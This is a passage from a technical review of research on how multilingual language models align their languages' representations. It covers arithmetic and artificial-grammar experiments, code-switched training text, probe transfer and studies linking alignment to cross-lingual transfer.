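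*A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with words. Suppose a few English sentences say which sea animals eat which, and only sharks eat their own kind. If a Welsh sentence contains *siarc* twice, *siarc* probably means "shark". If so, *eog*, the other animal that a *siarc* eats, means "salmon", and *bennog*, which an *eog* eats, means "herring". The sentence about sharks eating sharks has the same role as $a-a=0$ in the arithmetic.

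In these earlier studies, researchers set out to find the correspondence, but the bilingual transformer is not trained to find it. It could answer every question correctly, including those about max, while keeping the two languages' numbers in unrelated directions. Something else must therefore favour alignment, plausibly the shared layer. If the same weights do the arithmetic for both languages, each language's numbers must be arranged so that those weights give the right answers. Thousands of arrangements might work for addition alone, but only the matching one preserves the task when max is included. However, Riemenschneider and Frank caution that a trained model need not relate its languages by any task-preserving relabelling.

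Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers*, found a similar dependence on relations in models that did have to learn the correspondence. They trained one-layer transformers on two sets of entities with different tokens but the same relations, and gave the models most of the matching pairs. The models learned to match the remaining entities when there were many kinds of relation, but not when there were only 100. This is weaker evidence about alignment without translations, because the known pairs work like a dictionary.

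### Limits of the arithmetic experiment

Alignment is incomplete even with max. Cross-readout reaches only 0.125, so one language's output tokens usually give the wrong answer to an equation in the other. A cosine of 0.843 corresponds to an angle of about 33 degrees, whereas 113 numbers on a single circle are about 3 degrees apart. The models use several circles, which separates the numbers better, but picking one number out of 113 still requires a closer match than answering a yes-or-no question. That may be why the transfer scores are so much better than the cross-readout score.

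The selection of models could also exaggerate the effect. The researchers needed 72 training runs to obtain 20 usable models with addition and max, compared with 20 for addition alone. Most of the rejected runs only just missed the threshold, with a median of 97.4% on their weakest test. If models that align their languages are also slightly more accurate, they would be more likely to pass the threshold.

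Max is also the only operation that depends on the ordinary order of the numbers. Perhaps models represent size in a way that is easy to share. Combining addition with multiplication would separate the two explanations, because neither depends on order, but together they also rule out every relabelling except the one that changes nothing. None of the five conditions includes this combination.

The two languages describe exactly the same world, and even train on the same equations. Goldwasser and colleagues' theory gives an idea of what happens when the match is only partial. They model each language as a random network of relations between things. Their upper bound on the translation error contains a term proportional to

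$$\frac{\log n}{\alpha^2 d}$$

where $n$ is the number of things, $d$ is the average number of relations each one has, and $\alpha$ is the extent to which the two languages' relations agree. The term doesn't shrink with more text. If agreement falls by half, each thing needs four times as many relations to keep the term the same. Riemenschneider and Frank similarly expect rare entities, and languages with little text, to align less reliably.

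A one-layer model of arithmetic also differs greatly from a large language model. Riemenschneider and Frank point out that similar number circles exist in pretrained models, but the resemblance may be superficial. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found periodic patterns in the number vectors of every language model they examined, and even in how often each number occurs in text. In one older type of network, the patterns were strong, yet a linear classifier couldn't identify a number's last digit from its vector. Models also may not use their circles to compute. Llama-3.1-8B arranges the months in a circle, but in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that it works out six months after August by ordinary addition, adding 6 and 8 to get 14 and then converting 14 to February.

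Perfect symmetry is probably rare in the meanings of real words. Xu and Kanan checked 200 everyday objects, using similarities based on human judgements, and found no large rearrangement that came close to preserving the distances. If most words are identifiable in this sense, the harder question is why models sometimes leave them unaligned. Schäfer and colleagues used two copies of English, which have identical relations, far richer than those of addition and max. The copies stayed almost unaligned when each made up half of the text. An unequal mixture left the relations unchanged but improved alignment, as well as transfer on a set of English comprehension tasks.

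## Artificial grammars that share their upper rules

The arithmetic languages described the same facts but had almost no grammar. In October 2026, Doshi and colleagues trained transformers on pairs of artificial languages that share a grammar for meaning but differ in how they put that meaning into words. The experiments explain several features of real multilingual models, such as why translations are most similar in the middle layers. They also found that, unless some sentences mixed the two languages, the representations of the two languages had similar shapes but never shared coordinates, however much text the models received. This result is hard to reconcile with the arithmetic experiment.

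### Two languages from one tree

Doshi and colleagues use a *random hierarchy model*, which builds sentences as trees. A symbol at the top expands into two symbols, each of these expands into two more, and so on down to the bottom row, which contains the words. The model trained on these sentences receives only the words. In the multilingual version, two languages share symbols and rules in the upper levels but have different ones in the lower levels.

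A grammar with two levels is enough to show the idea. Let every sentence consist of two hidden symbols, either X Y or Z X, with equal probability. Both languages follow this upper rule, but they write the symbols differently:

| Hidden symbol | Language A | Language B |
|---|---|---|
| X | *a b* or *c a* | *p p* or *q r* |
| Y | *b c* or *c c* | *r p* or *q q* |
| Z | *a c* or *b b* | *p r* or *r q* |

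A translation pair comes from choosing the upper part once and writing it out in each language. For example, X Y could become *a b c c* in language A and *q r r p* in language B. The two sentences have the same meaning but no words in common. Within a language, no two symbols can be written as the same pair of words, so each complete pair identifies the symbol above it.

The main experiments used trees with four levels, 16 symbols at each level and four rules per symbol, which gives sentences of 16 words. The languages differ at one to three levels, and this number represents the distance between them.

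### Evidence up, predictions down

For such a grammar, an algorithm called belief propagation calculates the best possible prediction of the next word. After *a b* in language A, it works as follows:

1. Only X can be written *a b*, so the first hidden symbol is X.
2. Only the sentence type X Y begins with X, so the next symbol is Y.
3. Y is written *b c* or *c c*, so the next word is *b* or *c*, each with probability ½.

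After *q r* in language B, the algorithm also infers X and then Y, and predicts *r* or *q*. The input and output words differ between the languages, but the step from X to Y is the same.

The evidence is often incomplete. After *a* alone, X and Z are equally likely, because each has one wording that starts with *a*. The algorithm therefore passes on a number for every possible symbol. Let $u(s)$ measure how well the words seen below a point in the tree fit symbol $s$. On the way up, a parent $b$ collects evidence from its left and right children:

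$$u_{\text{parent}}(b)\propto\sum_{b\to(a_1,a_2)}u_{\text{left}}(a_1)\,u_{\text{right}}(a_2)$$

The sum runs over the rules for $b$, and a word that has not yet appeared counts as equally likely to be any word. On the way down, the prediction $d$ for a right-hand child combines the prediction for its parent with the evidence from its left-hand sibling:

$$d_{\text{right}}(a)\propto\sum_{b\to(a',a)}d_{\text{parent}}(b)\,u_{\text{left}}(a')$$

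A tree with $L$ levels takes $2L-1$ steps, which makes three for the small example and seven for a tree with four levels.

Doshi and colleagues built theoretical networks in which each layer stores the result of one more step of belief propagation, then compared them with trained eight-layer transformers. A linear map from the transformers' vectors could predict the contents of the theoretical layers fairly accurately and at about the expected depth. The transformers therefore seem to compute something close to belief propagation.

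This explains why similarity peaks in the middle layers. The early layers contain mostly words and low-level symbols, which differ between the languages, and the last layers contain the wording of the prediction. The shared symbols are most prominent in the layers between. Even there the match is imperfect, because the network still needs some language-specific information to choose the next word.

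### Information imbalance

To measure similarity, the study uses information imbalance, the score based on how highly one language's nearest neighbours rank in the other. Let $j_A(n)$ be the nearest neighbour of sentence $n$ in language A, and let $r_B(n,j)$ be the rank of sentence $j$ among the neighbours of $n$ in language B, where the nearest has rank 1. For $N$ sentences,

$$\Delta(A\to B)=\frac{2}{N^2}\sum_{n=1}^{N}r_B\big(n,j_A(n)\big)$$

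The score is the average rank divided by $N/2$, which is roughly the average rank for unrelated spaces. With 1,000 sentences, an average rank of 50 gives a score of 0.1. Lower scores mean greater similarity. The score can differ between the two directions, so Doshi and colleagues report the average of both.

Unlike the mutual nearest-neighbour score, information imbalance doesn't require a choice of $k$. But because it averages ranks, very different cases can get the same score. A score of about 0.05 could mean that every neighbour ranks around 25th out of 1,000, or that 95% rank first and the other 5% have random ranks. Like the other scores for shape, information imbalance ignores rotation.

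### When translations become more similar

The embeddings of translations were more similar when the languages differed in fewer levels, because the middle layers then represented more shared structure. The amount of training text had an equally clear effect. Transformers learn these grammars from the bottom up, and with too little text they learn only the lower rules, which are specific to each language. Similarity appeared once the models began to learn the shared levels, and it grew as they learned more of them and predicted words better. This gives a reason why better models of real languages also tend to be more alike.

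A language with little text should therefore match less well. When Doshi and colleagues reduced one language's share of a fixed amount of text, similarity fell steadily. A tenfold larger share reduced the information imbalance to about a third. An earlier study of a multilingual model trained on real languages found a much weaker effect in the same direction, with a language that had ten times the online presence scoring about a third lower.

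Separately trained transformers, one for each language, showed the same rise and fall across their layers. These models share no parameters, so the similarity must come from the shared upper rules and the task of predicting words. Zhou and colleagues found a similar pattern in the Goldfish models, where a rotation also retrieved translations best in the middle layers, although CKA was nearly the same in every layer.

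The explanation for the middle layers assumes that the network carries out the downward steps one after another. In these grammars every tree has the same form, so a network can instead learn a shortcut that carries out all the downward steps at once in its last layer, which makes translations most similar just before the output. Transformers trained without mixed-language sentences came closer to this shortcut. Similarity peaked in the middle layers again when a tenth of the language-specific parts appeared in the other language, or when the trees varied in form. Because real sentences vary in structure, Doshi and colleagues expect real models to need the full sequence of steps.

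### Removing what the previous layer predicts

The theory implies that the middle layers compute shared symbols while still carrying language-specific information from below. If so, subtracting the older information should make translations look more alike. Doshi and colleagues call what remains *layerwise novelty*. For the vector $h^{(k)}$ at layer $k$, it is

$$r^{(k)}=h^{(k)}-\big(W_kh^{(k-1)}+b_k\big)$$

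where $W_k$ and $b_k$ give the best linear prediction from the layer below, fitted on separate sentences. In the small example, one layer might store *a* and *b*, and the next might store *a*, *b* and X. Subtracting the predictable part would remove the words and leave mostly X.

Up to the middle of the network, novelty in the artificial grammars was more similar across languages than the full vectors were. After that it was less similar, because the shared symbols were old information by then and the subtraction removed them.

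They then tested Mistral-7B, OLMo-3-7B and EuroLLM-9B on European Parliament sentences in English paired with German, Romanian, Polish and Finnish. In the middle layers, novelty generally gave more similar neighbours than the full vectors did. Two simpler subtractions, removing the previous layer's vector itself or removing whatever the individual words' vectors could predict, helped less consistently. This is good support for the theory because these are real models that nobody designed to behave this way. It is evidence only about shape, and doesn't show that the languages share coordinates.

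### How much mixed text alignment needs

To test whether the two languages share coordinates, Doshi and colleagues took the transformer's vectors for sentences in language A and trained a linear classifier, or probe, to identify the hidden symbol at the lowest shared level. They then applied the probe unchanged to sentences in language B, as in zero-shot transfer.

They varied the amount of training text and the rate of code-switching, $\epsilon$, which is the probability that each language-specific part of a training sentence appears in the other language's wording. In the small example, *a b c c* might become *a b r p*, which is still a way of writing X Y.

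With no code-switching, the probe never worked well on the second language. More text made the two languages more similar in shape but did not align them. With some code-switching, the probe worked once there was enough text, and the amount required, $P$, followed

$$P_{\text{threshold}}\propto\frac{1}{\epsilon}$$

To learn that *a b* and *q r* both stand for X, a model needs examples of them in the same contexts. The sentence *a b r p* is one such example, because *a b* appears before language B's wording of Y, where *q r* could also appear. The number of such examples is proportional to $\epsilon P$, so if a million sentences are enough at a rate of 10%, ten million are needed at a rate of 1%.

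The trained models' results fit this law, but they don't determine the exponent precisely. With two language-specific levels, each sentence has four parts that can switch, so at a rate of 10%, about a third of the sentences contain at least one switch. Every switch preserves the meaning exactly, which makes the mixed text a very clean source of information about translations.

Belief propagation determines which probabilities a network should compute, but not the directions in which the network stores them, so it doesn't explain why alignment fails without mixed text. The theoretical networks put the two languages in separate coordinates by design. The evidence that the languages stay separate comes from the trained transformers.

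### Mixed text in real corpora

Large corpora contain a lot of mixed-language text by accident. *Investigating and Scaling up Code-Switching for Multilingual Language Model Pre-Training* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) found Chinese in 0.4% of the documents in an English web corpus, and English in about half of the documents in a Chinese corpus. Much of the English consisted of terms such as "Microsoft".

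They trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 60 billion English tokens and 600 million Chinese tokens. Replacing every mixed-language document with an unmixed one lowered a score for alignment between English and Chinese sentences from 0.66 to 0.43, and average accuracy on two Chinese tests from 37.9% to 32.8%. Replacing the same number of unmixed documents caused no such drops, so the new documents didn't cause them. But Chinese documents that contain English probably cover different subjects from those that don't, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of subject from the effect of mixing.

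Shao, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining*, got a different result for English paired with German, Spanish and French. They removed every document they identified as bilingual, about 2% of the text, and trained new 1.35-billion-parameter models. The table shows how this affected translation quality (BLEU) and precision at 1 in a middle layer, with no map between the languages.

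| Measure | All documents | Bilingual documents removed |
|---|---|---|
| Translation quality | 22.3 | 9.8 |
| Retrieving translated sentences | 93.7% | 92.5% |
| Retrieving translated words | 68.7% | 55.1% |

The sentences stayed almost as well aligned, and accuracy on XNLI hardly changed. The translation score fell sharply, but recovered to 20.2 when the researchers put back only the documents that contained translations. Putting back the code-switched documents instead raised it only to 12.4. Shao and colleagues count a document as code-switched if it has passages in different languages that are related in content but aren't translations of each other, so most of these documents lack the exact correspondence found in the artificial grammars.

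Their models still had two other links between the languages. All four languages use the Latin alphabet and the models had a single vocabulary, so the languages shared many anchors. The filter could also miss documents with only one or two per cent of their text in the other language. If the threshold law holds for real text, even a low rate of mixing could matter in a corpus of 120 billion tokens.

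### Adding code-switched text on purpose

Researchers have also created mixed-language text to improve alignment. Wang and colleagues used language models to replace words or sentences in English documents with Chinese translations. Adding 100 million Chinese tokens in this way improved Chinese test results as much as adding 2 billion tokens of ordinary Chinese. Replacing English text worked better than keeping it and adding the translation in brackets. Part of this efficiency comes from the models that made the replacements, which had already learned to translate.

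They also compared two models that had each received 2 billion additional Chinese tokens. After fine-tuning on English XNLI examples, the model trained on code-switched text scored 70.8% in Chinese and the one trained on ordinary Chinese scored 67.3%. Both scored about 80% in English, so the difference in Chinese came from better transfer rather than greater skill at the task.

Another 2025 method, by Yoo and colleagues, trains a model first on text with words switched into another language, then on text with whole sentences switched, and finally on text in one language at a time. The survey *A Two-Way Street* (2026) reports that the method transferred ability to Korean, Japanese and Indonesian. In *Feeding BabyLMs Macaroni*, Rooryck, Cai and colleagues (2026) used the same order to train small models from scratch on 100 million words of English, Dutch and Chinese. Retrieval of translations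 between English and Chinese rose from 5.5% to 61.4%, and the alignment lasted through the final stage, which had no mixed text. English and Dutch were already well aligned without any switching, probably because they share a script and many tokens.

Words that had never appeared inside a foreign sentence also moved closer to their translations, though less than words that had. This suggests that a limited number of links can align much of a vocabulary, as a rotation fitted on some words carries over to others. The links have to be between translations, however. When Rooryck and colleagues inserted random foreign words instead, alignment did not improve in the same way.

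Errors in the translations may also spoil the effect. In *Introducing Code-Switched Contexts to Cognitively-Inspired Bilingual Model Training*, Huang, Pohlmann and Beinborn (2026) switched about 10% of words using dictionaries they had extracted automatically from film and television subtitles. Retrieval from English to Dutch rose from 13.9% to 30.5%, but from English to Chinese it fell from 5.6% to 2.7%. Chinese words moved closer to their English translations, but also to unrelated English words. Huang and colleagues suspect that dictionary errors do more damage when two languages have little in common.

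### Why other models align without mixed text

Two earlier findings conflict with the claim that alignment requires mixed text. Wu and colleagues removed all anchors from real languages, and transfer fell only a little. Riemenschneider and Frank aligned two arithmetic languages by adding the max operation.

Hidden mixing doesn't fit the experiment without anchors very well, though it is the obvious explanation for real languages. With Wu and colleagues' language prefixes, an English phrase in a French article would presumably have counted as French, which would have cut its link to the same phrase in the English text. Masked training also inserts random words from the other language, but random insertions didn't align the models of Rooryck and colleagues. The models with separate embeddings had no such words and still transferred.

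Hidden mixing can't explain the arithmetic result either, since those languages had no mixed equations. In them, a number became aligned only when the relations ruled out every wrong match for it. Perhaps the artificial grammars are too symmetrical to rule out wrong matches, because hidden symbols could swap places without breaking any rule.

A rough calculation suggests that is unlikely. With 16 symbols and four rules for each, a random 64 of the 256 possible pairs are allowed at a given level. Swapping two symbols makes 30 couples of these pairs trade places. The list stays the same only if both members of each couple are allowed or both are forbidden. The probability of this is $(1/4)^2+(3/4)^2=0.625$ for one couple and $0.625^{30}$ for all 30, which is less than one in a million. There are 120 possible swaps, so about one random grammar in 10,000 would have a swap that leaves its list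 unchanged, and larger rearrangements that do so are rarer still. The shared rules therefore nearly always identify the symbols, yet the transformers didn't align them. This counts against the idea that identifiable relations are enough by themselves, though Riemenschneider and Frank don't claim that they are.

Differences in training are a more plausible explanation. The arithmetic models went through their training examples 50,000 times, compared with at most 128 times for the grammar models. Doshi and colleagues also analysed each model at the point where it predicted new sentences best. If alignment comes late, as it did in Dufter and Schütze's small BERT models, that point could have come before alignment appeared.

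The order of learning may matter too. The shared operations in the arithmetic languages apply directly to the number tokens, but the shared rules in the grammars apply to hidden symbols, so a model has to learn each language's wording before it can learn those rules. By then it may represent the two languages in separate directions, and learning the upper rules twice may be easier than sharing them. Real languages also resemble each other at lower levels, for instance in word frequency and word order, which could give a model earlier evidence about which words correspond.

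No one has tested these explanations directly. Doshi and colleagues trained only next-word models, so it is unknown whether masked training would align the same grammars without mixed sentences, as it seems to do for real languages. When one language had much less text than the other, they measured only similarity, not alignment. Schäfer and colleagues' cloned languages became better aligned under that condition, again without mixed text.

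## Whether closer alignment improves transfer

In the arithmetic experiment, a classifier transferred to the second language for exactly the numbers whose vectors were aligned. The link between alignment and transfer is harder to test in a real language model, because nobody knows in advance which directions a task depends on. Researchers usually compute one alignment score, such as precision at 1 for translated sentences, and compare it with transfer performance. The two tend to rise together across languages and models, but deliberately raising alignment often improves transfer less than the correlation suggests.

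### Correlations across languages and models

Deshpande and colleagues found some of the highest correlations in their experiments with altered languages. They measured alignment as the share of tokens whose nearest neighbour in the other script is the same token, and compared it with the accuracy lost by transferring to the altered language instead of fine-tuning on it directly. Higher alignment was associated with better transfer, with a rank correlation of 0.94 for XNLI, 0.93 for name recognition and 0.89 for part-of-speech labelling.

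These figures come from only about six conditions, which differ in word order or in the source of the text. For instance, taking one language's text from general web pages instead of Wikipedia lowered the name recognition score by 17 points. Such a change could harm alignment and transfer separately, so the correlation doesn't show that one causes the other.

Gaschi, Cerda and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the Relationship between Alignment and Cross-lingual Transfer in Multilingual Transformers*, studied real languages. They fine-tuned four multilingual masked models on English tasks and tested them in Arabic, Spanish, French, Russian and Chinese, with five random seeds each. They measured transfer as

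$$\frac{m_{\text{target}}-m_{\text{English}}}{m_{\text{English}}}$$

where $m$ is the score on the task. A model that scores 80% in English and 60% in Arabic gets −0.25.

To measure alignment, they took corresponding words from translated sentences and searched for each word's nearest neighbour. *Weak* alignment requires the translation to be nearer than any other word of the second language, and *strong* alignment requires it to be nearer than any other word of either language. If all the Arabic vectors lie far from all the English ones, weak alignment can still be perfect, but strong alignment will be close to zero. The table gives the rank correlation of each score with transfer.

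| Task | Last layer before fine-tuning, weak | Last layer before fine-tuning, strong | Second-to-last layer after fine-tuning, weak | Second-to-last layer after fine-tuning, strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part-of-speech labelling | 0.58 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Name recognition | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| XNLI | 0.51 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.92 |

All the correlations are positive, but for XNLI they range from 0.51 to 0.95 depending on the score and the layer. The 100 results are not independent, because they cover only 20 combinations of model and language, and the five runs of each model start from the same weights. Within a combination, runs that ended with better alignment did not reliably transfer better. The correlations therefore mostly reflect that some languages and some models do better on both alignment and transfer.

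Larger models trained to predict the next word show the same pattern. In *Middle-Layer Representation Alignment for Cross-Lingual Transfer in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Liu and Niehues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 on five languages to pick out details such as times and places from spoken requests. Across 25 other languages, accuracy correlated strongly with how well the middle layer had matched sentences with their translations before fine-tuning.

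Alignment also predicts success at in-context learning, in which a model infers a task from a few solved examples in the prompt, without any change to its weights. In *When English Isn't the Best Teacher*, Philippy, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave six models four examples in one language and a question in another, across 18 languages and seven tasks. CKA between the two languages at the last layer predicted the scores much better than similarity in grammar, ancestry or speech sounds did, though the strength of the correlation varied by task and model. Because CKA ignores rotation, the correlation is with how similar the two languages' embeddings are in shape, not with whether they share coordinates.

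A model may have both higher CKA and higher scores in the languages it knows best, so how well it knows a language could explain both. Another result in the same study suggests that the language of the question accounts for most of the variation. Languages with higher average scores when used for the questions had lower average scores when used for the examples, with a correlation of −0.93. But Philippy and colleagues left out each language's own questions when they calculated its average as the language of the examples. English questions are the easiest, so leaving them out lowers the average for English examples. If every task included every language, this calculation would give a correlation of −1 even if the language of the examples made no difference.

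### Aligned languages without transfer in a board game

Othello is a two-player game on an 8-by-8 board. Each move traps a line of the opponent's pieces between two of the player's own, and the trapped pieces change colour. Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2024), in *mOthello*, trained small transformers on lists of Othello moves written in artificial languages. In *atomic* languages, each square has its own token. In *split* languages, a move takes one to three tokens, and in *compositional* languages it takes two, one for the column and one for the row. The model predicts the next legal move in the same language. It never receives the board as input, but the board position is a meaning that all the languages could share.

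To test for alignment, Hua and colleagues trained a probe to classify each square as empty, black or white from the model's vectors for games in one language. They then applied it unchanged to games in the other language. When trained and tested on the same language, such a probe gets about 97% of the squares right. The table shows its accuracy across languages that share some tokens.

| Languages | No shared tokens | 1 | 2 | 4 |
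|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic and atomic | 0.53 | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Atomic and split | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.73 | 0.97 |
| Atomic and compositional | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.97 |

Symmetry may partly explain the failure without shared tokens. Rotating the board by 180 degrees, or reflecting it in either long diagonal, preserves the starting position and keeps every legal game legal. The squares of two atomic languages can therefore be matched in four ways that all fit the games. A shared token for one square off the long diagonals is enough to determine which match is correct. When the researchers trained a model on 20 atomic languages with no shared tokens, the languages formed clusters that were aligned internally but not with each other. This would be consistent with the clusters having settled on different rotations or reflections of the board.

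The transfer test had three steps:

1. Train a model in both languages on games that all start with the same three moves, so that it is weak at other openings.
2. Fine-tune it on games with any opening, in the first language only.
3. Check whether it has also become better at predicting legal moves in the second language.

With eight shared tokens, the languages were well aligned, but accuracy in the second language fell during fine-tuning. It rose only when Hua and colleagues had the model read moves in either language but always answer in a third set of tokens. With this change, accuracy for two atomic languages rose as much in the second as in the first.

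Hua and colleagues conclude that alignment is not sufficient for transfer, but their result mainly concerns tasks in which the model has to write in the second language. The probe did transfer, because its answers (empty, black and white) are the same in both languages. The ability to produce moves, which depends on output tokens that don't appear in the fine-tuning games, did not transfer. XNLI is more like the version with shared output tokens, since its three answers are the same in every language.

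### Training masked models to align translations

A more direct test is to increase alignment in a model of real languages. The usual method is a contrastive loss, which for a vector $s$ and its translation $t$ is

$$-\log\frac{\exp(\cos(s,t)/\tau)}{\sum_{h}\exp(\cos(s,h)/\tau)}$$

The sum covers $t$ and a sample of other vectors, and $\tau$ controls how much the closest wrong candidates matter. Training lowers the loss by moving $s$ towards its translation and away from the rest.

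Gaschi and colleagues applied this to pairs of words before fine-tuning on English. The table gives average scores in the five other languages. DistilmBERT is a smaller, six-layer version of multilingual BERT.

| Model | Part-of-speech labelling | With alignment | Name recognition | With alignment | XNLI | With alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilmBERT | 73.1 | 78.0 | 57.4 | 58.9 | 64.2 | 64.3 |
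| Multilingual BERT | 74.3 | 78.2 | 62.2 | 62.7 | 69.7 | 68.7 |
| XLM-R Base | 78.8 | 79.9 | 60.4 | 63.9 | 74.0 | 72.7 |

The largest gain was in Arabic part-of-speech tagging, where DistilmBERT's score rose from 51.0% to 66.8% when it was trained on alignment and the task together. This put it above XLM-R Large (65.1%), which has about five times as many parameters. Scores on XNLI barely improved, although XNLI had the strongest correlation between alignment and transfer.

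Fine-tuning changes alignment, which may explain the difference. In the last layer of multilingual BERT, fine-tuning on part-of-speech labelling reduced strong alignment between English and Arabic by 90%, whereas fine-tuning on XNLI made it more than six times as high. Gaschi and colleagues conclude that extra alignment training helps most where alignment is otherwise low. XLM-R Base improved on part-of-speech labelling when the word pairs for this training came from a dictionary, but not when they came from automatic alignment software.

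In *Why Better Cross-Lingual Alignment Fails for Better Cross-Lingual Transfer*, Veitsman, Liu and Schütze (2026) continued training XLM-R Base on translated sentences in one of four language pairs: German-English, English-Kazakh, Japanese-Kazakh or Korean-Kazakh. They used a contrastive loss for whole sentences, another for tokens, ordinary masked prediction, or a combination. They then taught each model two tasks in English, sorting sentences by topic and labelling parts of speech, and tested it in nine other languages. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points, with the range over the four language pairs.

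| Extra training | Topics, all weights fine-tuned | Topics, classifier only | Parts of speech, all weights fine-tuned | Parts of speech, classifier only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (accuracy in %) | 88 | 72 | 72 | 63 |
| Sentence loss | −1 to 0 | +10 to +15 | +1 to +2 | +1 to +4 |
| Token loss | −4 to −2 | −20 to −6 | −3 to +1 | −9 to +1 |
| Masked prediction | 0 to +1 | −4 to +2 | −2 to +2 | +6 to +10 |
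| All three | −1 to +1 | +10 to +13 | 0 to +4 | −4 to −1 |

The large gains appear only when the rest of the model is frozen, and they bring topic accuracy to at most 87%, just below ordinary fine-tuning. The sentence loss may also have raised accuracy by improving sentence vectors in every language rather than by improving transfer. English accuracy would help separate these two effects, but the main results cover only the other nine languages.

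The token loss made alignment worse, so its poor results don't count against a link between alignment and transfer. For Kazakh and English, the share of sentences with their translation among the five nearest fell by 67 percentage points. Comparing the sentence loss with masked prediction is more informative. Both improved retrieval by similar small amounts, but one mainly helped with topics and the other with parts of speech, so it was hard to tell from the retrieval score which task would benefit.

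Veitsman and colleagues explain this through gradients. A gradient is the direction in which a small change to the weights would most increase a loss, so training moves the weights the opposite way. If the gradients for alignment and for the task have a positive cosine, a small step that improves one also improves the other. A negative cosine means the two goals conflict. All but one of the 56 cosines lay between −0.10 and 0.18. They were mostly positive for topics and mostly zero or slightly negative for parts of speech.

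Nearly orthogonal gradients can explain why alignment training does little for a task, but they are weak evidence that the two conflict. The model has 270 million weights, and two random directions in a space with that many dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.00006, so a cosine of 0.18 is substantial agreement by comparison.

### Thirty-nine models and four tokenizers

In *Alignment without Transfer* (November 2026), von Rad, Stenetorp and Lu reported a way to change alignment without training on translations. They trained 39 next-word models of about a billion parameters each, 23 on one language and 16 on English paired with German, French, Arabic or Chinese. Within each language or pair, they varied only the tokenizer.

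Every tokenizer had a vocabulary of about 64,000 tokens, but the researchers built the vocabularies from text in 419, 20, five or two languages. A vocabulary covering 419 languages has few tokens for each, so it breaks German or Arabic words into more fragments than one covering only the languages under study.

They measured alignment with MEXA, an existing score based on translated sentences. Let $S_{ij}$ be the cosine similarity, at a given layer, between English sentence $i$ and sentence $j$ in the other language. For $n$ pairs,

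$$\mathrm{MEXA}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\Big(S_{ii}>\max_{j\ne i}\{S_{ij},\,S_{ji}\}\Big)$$

The bold 1 means a pair counts as correct if the condition in brackets holds. Each sentence must be the other's nearest match, so a pair that matches from English to German but not from German to English doesn't count. This makes MEXA stricter than precision at 1. MEXA also compares the embeddings without first fitting a rotation between the languages, so a high score requires shared coordinates.

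Tokenizers that covered fewer languages gave much higher MEXA scores in the lower half of the network. English and German first reached 0.90 at layer 13 with the 419-language tokenizer, and at layers 12, 11 and 10 with the 20-, five- and two-language tokenizers. The trend was less regular for French, and for Chinese the score dropped from the five-language tokenizer to the two-language one. Models with better tokenizers also predict text better, but about three quarters of the effect remained when von Rad and colleagues allowed for this.

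Their measure of transfer compares a bilingual model with a monolingual one that has read the same number of tokens in the language being tested:

$$\text{transfer}=\frac{L_{\text{mono}}-L_{\text{bi}}}{L_{\text{mono}}}$$

$L$ is the error in predicting ordinary text in that language. If the German model's error is 1.00 and the English-German model's is 1.01, transfer into German is −1%. The table gives averages over the four language pairs.

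| Languages covered by the tokenizer | Transfer into the other language | Transfer into English |
|---|---|---|
| 419 | −0.19% | −2.76% |
| 20 | −0.69% | −3.08% |
| 5 | −0.68% | −2.43% |
| 2 | −0.65% | −2.29% |

Every tokenizer was within half a percentage point of its column's average, and transfer into the other language was best with the tokenizer that had the worst alignment. The differences between languages were clearer. Adding English helped French, made little difference to German, and hurt Arabic and Chinese.

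Von Rad and colleagues tested whether training on English as well as German makes a model better at predicting German text. On average it didn't, probably because the two languages have to share the same number of parameters. This differs from zero-shot transfer, in which a model learns a task in English and is then tested on it in German. Even if the languages were perfectly aligned, the benefit of sharing might only offset the loss of capacity, so German prediction wouldn't improve, but a classifier trained in English could still work in German. The study is therefore good evidence that alignment doesn't guarantee more efficient learning, but it provides little evidence about zero-shot accuracy.

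A further test in the same study suggests that the higher alignment did affect how the models work. The researchers took facts that a model knew in both languages and found the 100 neurons that contributed most to each answer. They then switched off either the neurons they had found in the other language or those they had found in the language being tested. If $d$ is the resulting drop in the log-probability of the correct answer, and $b$ is the drop from switching off neurons for a different fact, the degree of sharing is

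$$\frac{d_{\text{other}}-b_{\text{other}}}{d_{\text{own}}-b_{\text{own}}}$$

A value of 1 would mean that neurons from the other language matter as much as the language's own. With the 419-language tokenizer, the ratio was 0.34 for French and 0.10 for Arabic. With the two-language tokenizer, French reached 0.56 and Arabic 0.33, while Chinese changed little. Shared neurons could make a fact learned in one language easier to access in another, though this test used only facts that the models already knew in both.

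All the models are the same size, and each was trained with only one seed. The 95% confidence intervals for the tokenizers' effects extend about half a point either way, so a small effect on transfer is still possible.

### Interventions that improve accuracy

Liu and Niehues got better results by aligning languages while training the model on the task. They alternated ordinary task steps with contrastive steps that bring translated sentences closer together at the middle layer. For the weakest languages, a few hundred sentence pairs were enough. The table gives scores from 0 to 100 for picking out details from requests. The model had no labelled examples in any of the 15 test languages, but five of them were used in the alignment steps.

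| Measure | Llama 3, task only | Llama 3, with alignment | Qwen 2.5, task only | Qwen 2.5, with alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 15 languages | 60.2 | 61.7 | 53.5 | 55.3 |
| The five aligned languages | 51.7 | 55.5 | 41.6 | 46.5 |
| Retrieval of translations, average over layers | 39.4 | 73.2 | 20.9 | 20.5 |

The other ten languages gained only about 0.4 points on average. The method therefore mostly helps languages for which the model receives translations, and some of that gain may come from the extra exposure to the language. Qwen also improved slightly more than Llama, even though its average retrieval score didn't rise. Either averaging over layers obscures the relevant change, or the gain has another source.

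In September 2026, Yamamoto, Kumon and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Representation Alignment by Token-Level Optimal Transport in a Language-Agnostic Space*, introduced a method called CAROT. It changes a model's vectors while the model is running and leaves its weights alone. For a question in Japanese, it works like this:

1. Run the model on the question and on its English translation, and stop at an early or middle layer.
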